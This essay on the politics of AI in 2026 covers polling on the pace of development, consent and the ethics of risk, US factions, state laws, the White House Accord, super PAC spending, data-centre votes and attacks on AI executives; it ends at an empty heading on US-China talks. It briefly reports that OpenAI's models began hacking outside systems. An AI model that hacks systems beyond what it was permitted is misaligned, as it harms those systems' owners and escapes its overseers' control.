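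However, expertise settles only part of the question. An engineer can estimate the chance of a crash, but the passengers should decide whether the trip is worth that risk. Similarly, a researcher who could estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe would have no special knowledge of how much risk a cure for cancer is worth. Researchers also disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, and many of those with the best knowledge of the most advanced models work for the companies that sell them.

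Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) show in *The AI expectations gap* how much such insiders' expectations differ from the public's. In August 2026 they asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees mostly the same questions. Among the employees, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the employees, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then.

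In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. On this point, the groups seem to differ more in their forecasts than in how they reason from them. If the employees are right, most voters underestimate what they are being asked to accept. But the employees' forecasts may be biased upward, because their company needs rapid progress and people who expect little from AI are unlikely to apply there.

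In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) say that writers who warn of human extinction, such as Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, favour government by experts and sideline democratic deliberation. The charge fits some proposals but not the best-known recent one, from the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded.

In October 2025 the institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence at least until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signers include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

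The call sensibly divides the decision between scientists, who would judge whether people can build superintelligence safely, and the public, who would judge whether they want it built. But the call is only a sentence long, and it doesn't specify whether 60% of researchers would be a consensus, who would count as a researcher, or whether "public" means Americans or everyone. Because both conditions have to hold, either group could block a system that was safe and beneficial. The signers presumably think blocking such a system is better than making a mistake nobody can undo.

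### What American voters want

An electorate has a better claim than experts to decide how much risk is worth taking. Every adult citizen has one vote, officials and courts can enforce the resulting laws, and voters can change their minds at the next election. American voters matter most here because most of the leading companies are in the United States.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation. In the poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives the shares who chose each of the other answers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026)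 covers a similar question with a "not sure" option. The results look quite different when pollsters ask what people want done.

| Survey | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC (Labow; Ortutay and Sanders) | 2,140 US adults, 24–28 September 2026, margin of error 2.9 points | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, 17–23 February 2026 | How fast is AI advancing? | Too quickly 63%, about right 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
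| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, September 2026 | Which of four options is closest to what US companies should do? | Slow down 47%, stop until someone can evaluate safety 30% |
| Anthropic | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, late 2025 | Which three actions would best ensure that AI benefits humanity? | Make companies liable for harm 47%, put safety before growth 44%, slow AI for safety 27% |

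More than three quarters of Americans chose slowing or stopping AI development when Quinnipiac asked only about its pace, but just 27% put slowing it down among their top three actions in Anthropic's survey. Opinion may have shifted in the months between the surveys, especially after the incidents of summer 2026. People can also think AI is moving too fast and still care more about making companies pay for the harm they cause.

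*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of randomly chosen participants. Pew asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel, and let them say they were equally concerned and excited. 9% were more excited than concerned, 52% were more concerned, and 37% chose the middle option. Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults whether AI would do more good or more harm in their daily lives, and 34% said more good. The share of optimists depends heavily on the wording, but pessimists outnumbered optimists in all five surveys.

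Pollsters get less consistent answers about who should be in charge. When Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, the technology industry came first with 28%, ahead of state governments (26%) and Congress (24%). But AI companies came last when Anthropic asked Americans whom they trusted to make decisions.

None of these answers amounts to a decision on policy. Someone who answers "too fast" could want a six-week delay or a permanent ban. The questions also rarely include a tradeoff. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but slower development isn't much of a sacrifice for people who already want it. A harder question is whether they'd accept the standards if that meant a cancer drug came five years later.

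Many people have also never had a reason to think the question through. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours that on some AI questions, around a fifth of people choose "not sure" when Pew offers it. Even if everyone had a settled opinion, different majorities could prefer racing to pacing, pacing to stopping, and stopping to racing.

Still, the polls do undermine one claim. Nobody can say that the American public has agreed to a race to superintelligence.

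### Everyone affected

Even a clear vote in the United States would leave out about 96% of the world's people. The *all-affected principle* in democratic theory is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political scientist Robert Dahl discussed a version of it in 1970. The principle explains why a town shouldn't be free to vote to dump its sewage in a river that another town drinks from.

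Critics usually object that the principle of giving a say to everyone a decision affects includes too many people. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that nobody can say whom a decision affects until they know what was decided. To be safe, a country would have to include everyone who might be affected by any of the options, so nearly everyone in the world would have a vote on nearly everything. That would be absurd for a local decision such as setting a parking charge, but much less so for decisions about superintelligence, which might kill or enrich people everywhere.

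Robert Nozick also objected to the principle that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. If four men propose to the same woman, her answer greatly affects all of them, but they don't get to vote on it. Some interests, however strong, give people no right to a share in the decision. A farmer in Kenya has a strong claim against American companies that might get her killed. A German company that would like to buy an American model has a much weaker claim, more like the suitors'. So the principle gives foreigners a better case for a say over the risks of AI than over who may use it.

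An alternative, the *all-subjected principle*, gives a vote only to people who must obey the resulting law. This fits existing states well, but it would leave the Kenyan farmer with no say, since American law on data centres doesn't bind her.

Future people may be affected most, and they can't vote anywhere. Wales has a commissioner who speaks for future generations but can only advise public bodies, not block them. A representative with real power would probably want more caution than living voters do. Someone born in 2150 would care little whether superintelligence arrived in 2030 or 2045, but would care enormously whether people survived its arrival. A person who is 70 now might live to benefit from its cures if it arrived in 2030, but not if it arrived in 2045.

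It is also unclear who these future people are. A long delay would change when couples meet and have children, so different people would be born. If everyone died, there would be no future people, so some philosophers conclude that the loss of the future would wrong nobody, though the people who died would certainly have been wronged.

### Asking the world

If advanced AI affects everyone, humanity as a whole seems to have the best claim to choose its course, but it has no way to make a collective decision. In the United Nations General Assembly, Tuvalu has the same vote as India, and many delegates represent governments that their own people can't vote out. A world body strong enough to overrule the United States and China might itself be dangerous. AI companies would also keep making the decisions while people argued about how to set one up.

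A world vote might not slow AI down, either. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found nearly equal numbers of people excited and nervous, often the same people. According to Ipsos' *The British reserve*, the survey covered 32 countries and asked about "products and services using AI". On average, 50% said these made them nervous, compared with 62% in Britain.

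Ipsos surveys people online, so in poorer countries its samples are more urban and better educated than the population. Answers to its question are also a poor guide to views on superintelligence, since someone can be excited about a translation app and terrified of a machine smarter than any human. Still, Americans who want the world to have a say may find that much of it is keener on AI than they are.

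People might give more useful answers if they first had time to learn and argue. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran such an exercise for Meta in October 2023, with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read background material, discussed chatbots in small online groups, questioned experts, and answered the same survey before and after. By the end, most participants in each country thought that AI had had a positive effect. Most also thought it was acceptable for chatbots to draw on a user's past conversations and to seem human, as long as users knew.

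Unlike "too fast", these are conditional answers that a rule-maker could use. But Meta sponsored the exercise, and the questions were about how chatbots should behave. Nobody asked the participants whether Meta should build superintelligence, and Meta didn't have to follow their advice. A similar exercise on the pace of AI development would need an organiser with no commercial interest in the result, participants from many more countries, and a government that had promised at least to reply.

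For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer questioned far more people, in 159 countries and 70 languages. The company learned what they hope for and fear, but they were all Claude users. Each spoke only to the interviewer, so no one had to answer another person's objections.

### Risks that people never agreed to

Even if a government held a fair vote, and 60% of voters chose the benefits of superintelligence despite a 1% chance that it would kill everyone, the other 40% would face the same risk without having agreed to it. Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculation never mentions consent, and his objection applies to these voters.

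Unanimous consent can't be the test for every risk. Planes fly over people who have never agreed to it, and if each had a veto, nobody could fly. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that people may expose someone to a risk if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving roughly passes this test, because drivers endanger each other but nearly everyone gains from having roads.

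Superintelligence might pass it too if everyone shared in the benefits, but no one has arranged for that. The risk is also much larger. About 40,000 of the 340 million people in the United States die on the roads each year, so a 1% chance of death equals the risk from about 85 years of American traffic, taken all at once.

A minority accepts defeat in a democracy partly because it may win next time. Voters can lower a speed limit that turns out to be too high, but they couldn't reverse a decision that led to extinction. People who bet their own savings don't gain the right to bet their neighbours', so the fact that the majority would also be risking their own lives does little to justify their choice.

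Giving every objector a veto would go too far, because it would let them impose the risks of a world without superintelligence, including its diseases, on everyone else. One compromise would be to let ordinary majorities decide on reversible steps, but require much broader support and better evidence for irreversible ones. Amending the US Constitution already takes far more than a bare majority, and the "strong public buy-in" in the Statement on Superintelligence seems to be a similar requirement.

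A majority that voted to wait would also make some people worse off, mainly those who are already ill. In Anthropic's survey, 48% of Americans put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that launching superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that waiting a year lowers this to 16%. Suppose also that a woman has an even chance of dying within the year from an illness that superintelligence would cure. Her chance of surviving is 80% if the launch is now, but only 42% if it is a year away. For a healthy young man with a one in a thousand chance of dying this year, waiting raises the chance of surviving from 80% to about 84%. Judging by their own survival, each would be right to prefer a different launch date.

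Governments already make sick people wait for drugs to be tested. In 2007 an American appeals court ruled that terminally ill patients had no constitutional right to drugs that had passed only the first stage of safety testing. Many people thought this was cruel, and in 2018 Congress passed a law that lets some of these patients try such drugs. But a patient who takes one mostly risks her own life, which she can consent to do, whereas she can't consent to a risk on behalf of the young man or the Kenyan farmer.

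A majority may therefore make her wait if the danger to others is real and the delay reduces it. But it would be actively keeping a possible cure from her, so it would owe her a serious effort to find another one. It could exempt narrow medical systems from the slowdown and pay to speed up clinical trials, since at their current pace trials would delay many cures even if AI designed them tomorrow.

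## Conflict within countries, from elections to violence

Whatever a majority decides about AI, some people will think the decision threatens their lives or livelihoods and may not accept it. In 2026 Americans fought over AI in elections, legislatures and town meetings, and a few turned to violence.

### The groups and where they overlap

| Group | What they want | Main reason | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
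| **Accelerationists** | Fast development and few rules | Profit, cures, staying ahead of China | President Donald Trump, the investor Marc Andreessen |
| **Advocates of pacing** | Slower growth in capabilities, with outside checks | Safety research needs time | Amodei, Altman |
| **Advocates of a pause or ban** | A halt, or no superintelligence at all | AI might escape control or kill everyone | Senator Bernie Sanders, several protest groups |
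| **Critics of present harms** | Rules for the AI already in use | Talk of superintelligence distracts from real victims | The researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender |
| **Opponents of data centres** | A say over what companies build nearby | Power bills, pollution, land | Voters in Ohio, Maine and Kansas |

The argument over how fast to develop AI became a national political issue in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly resigned and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Amodei then called for pacing AI development. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) reports that Trump responded with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", while Barack Obama wanted the public involved in the decisions and Kamala Harris called for federal oversight and international agreements.

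The groups don't match the Republican and Democratic parties well. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, signed the same call to prohibit superintelligence as AI researchers who probably share few of his other opinions. Sanders, a socialist, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, both distrust the big AI companies. There is even an accelerationist argument for pacing, which *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) sums up as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", presumably because an industry that avoids disasters won't have to keep stopping to deal with them.

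Gebru, Bender and two colleagues criticized the 2023 call for a pause for focusing on imaginary future minds while companies were already exploiting workers, copying people's work without permission and concentrating power. But they wanted regulators to require AI companies to be more open, and so do most people who fear that AI could cause human extinction.

Opposition to data centres brings the most people together. Someone who fears human extinction from AI and someone who fears a higher electricity bill can vote for the same local ban. Their alliance is fragile, because a developer that offers to build its own power plant and cut local taxes may win over the second voter without addressing the first voter's fear.

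### State laws and a proposed ban

In Congress, accelerationists have mainly sought to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a long moratorium on state AI laws. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but states kept passing them.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California already has a similar law. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

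These laws are modest, given how hard people are fighting over them. They require disclosure and audits but don't limit how fast AI is developed. The fine for a first violation in New York is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. Accelerationists are probably more worried about the prospect of fifty different sets of state rules, and of stricter laws to come.

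OpenAI has been on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, wrote in September that the company wanted mandatory national safety requirements and would keep supporting some state legislation, ABC News reported. Meanwhile, its president, Greg Brockman, was among the biggest donors to a campaign for light regulation and a national law that would override the states.

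Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the list of traits would cover existing products. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. Democrats will control that Congress, but to enact it they would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

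### The White House Accord

Trump preferred to let the companies regulate themselves. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of oversight that each company should set up:

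1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including any ability to help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The company should also make sure that its models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor who checks the controls again.
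4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that somebody acts on them.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its layers could catch a careless mistake, since several people would have to miss it. They would do less about a risk that the company's leaders had decided to take, because the accord gives nobody outside the company the power to stop them. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI had people who noticed the danger but nobody who could overrule management.

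The signers read the accord differently. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as already a success. The text mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Eleven days earlier, subscribers had sued several of them for allegedly coordinating.

When reporters asked Trump whether his support for data centres would hurt Republicans in the November elections, he replied that the companies would make communities "happy" about the centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

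### What the money bought

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in 2026. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single set of national rules, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats. AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

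More than a quarter of that money went into one primary. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman and co-author of the RAISE Act, ran for a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat is still likely to go to an opponent of Leading the Future.

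The AI industry may still consider its midterm spending worthwhile. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says the industry's super PACs aim to block state rules and punish the legislators who push them. A state legislator considering a bill like the RAISE Act now knows that she could lose a later race for Congress because of it.

The networks were more timid in the general election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that they changed tactics after a backlash from both parties. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. Leading the Future's largest bet on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to the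 Democratic candidate, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

On 3 November, most of the Republicans whom either network had backed in close races lost. But Republicans did very badly in general, with Democrats winning control of Congress and gaining at least 262 seats in state legislatures, so these losses aren't good evidence of a revolt against AI money. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centres with helping some Democrats. That seems likely, but nobody can say how many would have won without it.

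Some of the most striking figures cover crypto as well as AI. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. However, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that about $170 million of the $250 million came from crypto, and that the most expensive defeat, in Ohio, was crypto's. Still, Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

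### Forty out of forty-one

The results on data centres were much clearer. On the same day, voters decided 41 local ballot measures on the subject and sided with limiting construction in 40 of them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoria among the measures that passed. The only exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain large developments. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding.

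The voters' reasons were mostly local. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) mentions electricity costs and local control. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) adds pollution and notes that Black environmental organisers had been fighting it for years.

These places aren't typical of the country, since a town is more likely to vote on data centres if many of its residents are already angry about one. The results are still impressive, because campaigns that start out popular often lose once the other side makes its case.

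A town that votes to ban data centres has made a collective choice that it can enforce. But developers can build elsewhere, so such votes would slow AI only if so many places refused that companies ran out of good sites. Some of the measures also leave room for a bargain. Perry, Ohio, will allow certain tax incentives for very large data centres if they give the community financial guarantees.

### De Garis's war

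Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who tried to build artificial brains, predicted a war over whether to build advanced AI. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he wrote that people would learn during this century to build "artilects", godlike machines vastly more intelligent than any human. The two sides would be *Cosmists*, who would want to build artilects as the next step in evolution and almost as a religion, and *Terrans*, who would want to stop the Cosmists because the machines might exterminate humanity.

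De Garis thought the Terrans would have to strike first, since nobody could defeat the artilects once they existed. The Cosmists would see this coming and arm themselves. He expected the war to kill billions. He leaned towards the Cosmists but admitted he was torn.

His forecast needs four premises:

1. Both sides believe that everything is at stake.
2. No compromise is available.
3. People form two organised sides.
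4. Both sides can get weapons that kill on an enormous scale.

Many advocates of a ban believe that everyone might die, so there are real Terrans in 2026. Cosmists are much rarer. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has argued that people shouldn't resist succession by machines, but most accelerationists think AI will be good for humans, and want it to make them rich, cure diseases or keep China behind. If they became convinced that it would kill them, most would presumably change sides, which a true Cosmist would not do. Some voters also object to AI for smaller reasons, such as the noise from a data centre.

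There is plenty of room for compromise now. A government can require waiting periods, audits or limits on research compute, and a town can ask for guarantees. De Garis could reply that this room will shrink, because a company one step from superintelligence can delay the launch but can't launch only part of it. This is a good point, and one reason people who want rules would rather agree on them early.

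The premise that there are two sides fits the facts worst. There are at least five groups, and they overlap. Anthropic builds frontier AI and pays for campaigns to restrain it. Both super PAC networks support candidates from both parties, and millions of people who worry about AI use it every day. Political scientists have long thought that divisions like these make civil conflict less likely, because people who are opponents on one question are allies on another. Mass unemployment might change that by giving people who now disagree a common enemy.

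Neither protesters nor investors have weapons that could kill millions. Governments do, so de Garis's war would require the two sides to control different governments or split an army between them. An attack by one government on another to stop it building superintelligence would be a war between states. De Garis's scenario may become more plausible if AI makes biological weapons easier to build, which is one of the risks that companies agreed to monitor under the White House Accord.

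De Garis got his death toll by extending a trend. The Napoleonic Wars killed perhaps 4 million people, and the Second World War, 130 years later, killed perhaps 60 million. At that rate, the toll of the worst wars doubles about every 33 years and passes a billion around 2080. But the trend is based on very few data points, and no war since 1945 has come close to matching it.

So nothing like the artilect war is in sight within any country. Violence on a much smaller scale could happen more easily, because one person can carry it out without an army.

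### The Luddites

People have attacked machines before. In 1811, stocking-makers around Nottingham began breaking into workshops at night and smashing knitting frames in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. They wanted employers to stop making shoddy stockings on wide frames, hiring untrained workers and cutting pay. They didn't object to machines as such, and had worked with knitting frames for generations. In Yorkshire, the croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand, had a more basic complaint, since the new shearing frames could replace them altogether.

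They had tried legal methods first. Croppers had petitioned Parliament to enforce old laws that protected their trade, but Parliament repealed those laws in 1809. Most of the workers couldn't vote, and the law banned unions.

The Luddites destroyed roughly 1,000 knitting frames in the first year or so. The government sent more than 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties, a larger force than Wellington had first taken to fight Napoleon's army in Portugal. In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. That April, guards at a Yorkshire mill fatally shot two attackers, and Luddites then murdered William Horsfall, who owned another mill. In January 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men. Sporadic attacks continued until 1816.

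The violence led some Nottingham employers to raise pay for a while, but it didn't save the trades. Within a generation, machines had replaced the croppers, and nobody had compensated them.

The people who attacked wide knitting frames around Nottingham in 1811 had whole villages to hide them, because their neighbours did the same work and had the same grievance. Today's opponents of AI are more numerous but have much less in common. The bigger difference is that they can vote, sue, form unions and run for office. Fortune (2026) reports that in April 2026, a town of 12,000 near St. Louis voted out every council member up for re-election after the council approved a data centre.

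### Attacks on people and power lines

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after a reported threat from a former member of Stop AI, a group that blocks office entrances as civil disobedience. WIRED reported that he had just left the group, which said it remained committed to non-violence.

The next spring, two homes were attacked within a week. On 6 April 2026 someone fired at the house of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre. Thirteen bullets hit the house, and investigators reportedly found a note reading "No Data Centers", according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*.

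On 10 April a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and then went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he struck the glass doors with a chair. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) alleges that he came to kill Altman and carried a document that urged others to kill AI executives and gave names and addresses. He faces up to 20 years in prison on one federal charge and up to 10 on another. California has also charged him with attempted murder.

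He has pleaded not guilty. At a hearing in July, his lawyer said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). thezvi noted at the time, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, that there may have been a second attempt against Altman soon after the first.

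Threats have been more common than attacks, and many target people much less famous than Altman. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against local officials and arrests of residents at public meetings. The Soufan Center (2026), which studies extremism, found that the most common online threat was to sabotage data centres.

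Germany has had fewer shootings and more sabotage. In January 2026 an attack on power cables in Berlin cut off 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. An anarchist network called Vulkangruppe claimed responsibility, citing fossil fuels and the power consumption of AI data centres among its reasons. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) attributes at least 13 attacks to the network since 2011, including one in 2024 that stopped production at Tesla's factory near Berlin for days. The network was attacking infrastructure long before ChatGPT existed, so AI probably didn't create it, but has given it a new justification. The Berlin attack harmed thousands of households, while the AI industry it was partly aimed at runs most of its data centres elsewhere.

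Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, sees two patterns in the attacks. Some attackers target people who represent technology, hoping to inspire imitators, while others target infrastructure, hoping to bring the system down. He finds scattered individuals and cells choosing similar targets, but no coordinated international campaign. Nobody knows exactly how many attacks there have been, because researchers have no complete database and have often classified them as anarchist or environmentalist.

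### How pause groups responded

Moreno-Gama had been a member of the public online forum of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. The group condemned the attack in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). According to the statement, he had posted 34 messages in about two years and had no role in PauseAI's campaigns. None of the messages openly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous, and they banned him after the attack.

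*Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Stop AI condemned the attack too, and that both groups denied he had ever been a member. Aguirre called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026).

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, partly blamed "incendiary rhetoric" about AI. People who sincerely think AI may kill everyone can't honestly describe it as a minor concern, but someone who hears them may conclude that anything is justified to prevent a catastrophe.

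That conclusion is wrong even for someone who cares only about results. Executives are about as replaceable as inventors. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, the company appointed two interim chief executives within three days and kept training models. An assassination would remove one executive and make the people who want to slow AI look like the danger. thezvi, who is very worried about AI, wrote that violence is ineffective and would be immoral even if it worked.

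History gives some support to the claim that violence is less effective. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the non-violent ones succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Most of those campaigns aimed to overthrow a government or win independence, and some movements may have turned violent because their cause was already hopeless. The figures therefore can't predict how a campaign against AI would go, but they provide no evidence that violence would work better.

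### What produces a violent fringe

Worry about AI is far too common to predict who will become violent. About 170 million American adults think AI is developing too fast. If one in ten million of them became violent, there would be 17 attackers. Researchers who study political violence therefore look for what leads a tiny minority to violence when everyone else stays peaceful.

The political scientist Martha Crenshaw argued in 1981 that terrorism tends to come from people with a real grievance who see no other way to influence politics. The sociologist Donatella della Porta, who compared militants in several countries, found that small groups often split off from larger protest movements after harsh policing, or while competing with rival groups to seem more committed. As these small groups became isolated, their members heard fewer and fewer arguments against violence.

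Some of this applies to AI in 2026. The grievances are real, and many people believe that time is short. The Soufan Center found widespread frustration with companies and governments that seem indifferent. Potential attackers also have someone to imitate. Moreno-Gama had reportedly talked of "Luigi'ing" technology executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare. Lubrano cites researchers who argue that AI executives may be unusually tempting targets, because when someone loses a job to software it is hard to say who is responsible, and a famous executive is easy to blame.

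But political channels are mostly open. Opponents of data centres keep winning at the ballot box, which gives them good reason to keep voting. A federal law that cancelled the local bans they had just won would weaken that reason. People who want to stop superintelligence have achieved less, since Congress hasn't passed a ban and the White House Accord is voluntary.

The main pause groups have also competed to condemn violence rather than to escalate it. PauseAI argues that without organised, peaceful movements there would be more "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". That argument serves PauseAI's interests, but it fits della Porta's findings. Still, Moreno-Gama spent two years on the group's forum and, if the prosecutors are right, went to San Francisco anyway. A political movement also can't do much about psychosis.

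The police response could reduce the risk of violence or increase it. In May 2026, American law enforcement warned of anti-technology extremism linked to AI. The OECD's incident monitor, in *US Law Enforcement Warns of Potential Anti-Tech Extremism Linked to AI* (2026), raised the concern that officials were watching people merely for criticising AI. Lubrano (2026), in *A Silent Escalation*, calls for better protection for executives, researchers and power grids, but warns that treating peaceful critics as a security threat would confirm what extremists already tell them. It might also drive the angriest people off public forums like PauseAI's, where a moderator noticed one odd message.

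## Conflict between states, from export controls to war

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and no court or police force stands above them, as it does above the winners and losers of a vote on AI within one country. In 2026 they quarrelled over chips and accused each other of bad faith, but their presidents also met three times and agreed on a few precautions.

### Chips, bought and rented

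The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In November 2026 the best chip Chinese companies could buy with an American licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that China had ordered few of them while it tried to build its own chips, and that it was "probably many years behind". But he was defending his government's policy, and the small number of orders might also mean that China has learned to do without American chips because of the controls.

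A Chinese company can use a chip that never enters China by renting time on it in a foreign data centre. The Commerce Department issued a rule against this on 16 November. As the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen.

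Losing access to rented chips could hurt Chinese developers a good deal. According to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

The two governments also disagree about *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of another developer's model. In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of using distillation in "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of Claude and GPT. China's Commerce Ministry replied that many AI companies use distillation and that the United States wanted a monopoly, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

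### Beijing's answer to a slowdown

In his September essay on pacing, Amodei said that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China. He also said that a Chinese lead would put the world in grave danger, and that the United States should keep withholding its best chips and chipmaking equipment. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

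Beijing rejected Amodei's terms but did not dispute that AI is dangerous. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks, and Xi wants a global framework for governing AI. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing has an obvious question: if the United States wants help with safety while restricting China's compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

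Amodei could answer that without the chip controls, American companies wouldn't have enough of a lead to slow down at all. That may well be true, but it gives China no reason to slow down too. The United States would have more to offer if it were willing to trade access to chips for limits and inspections.

### What the presidents agreed

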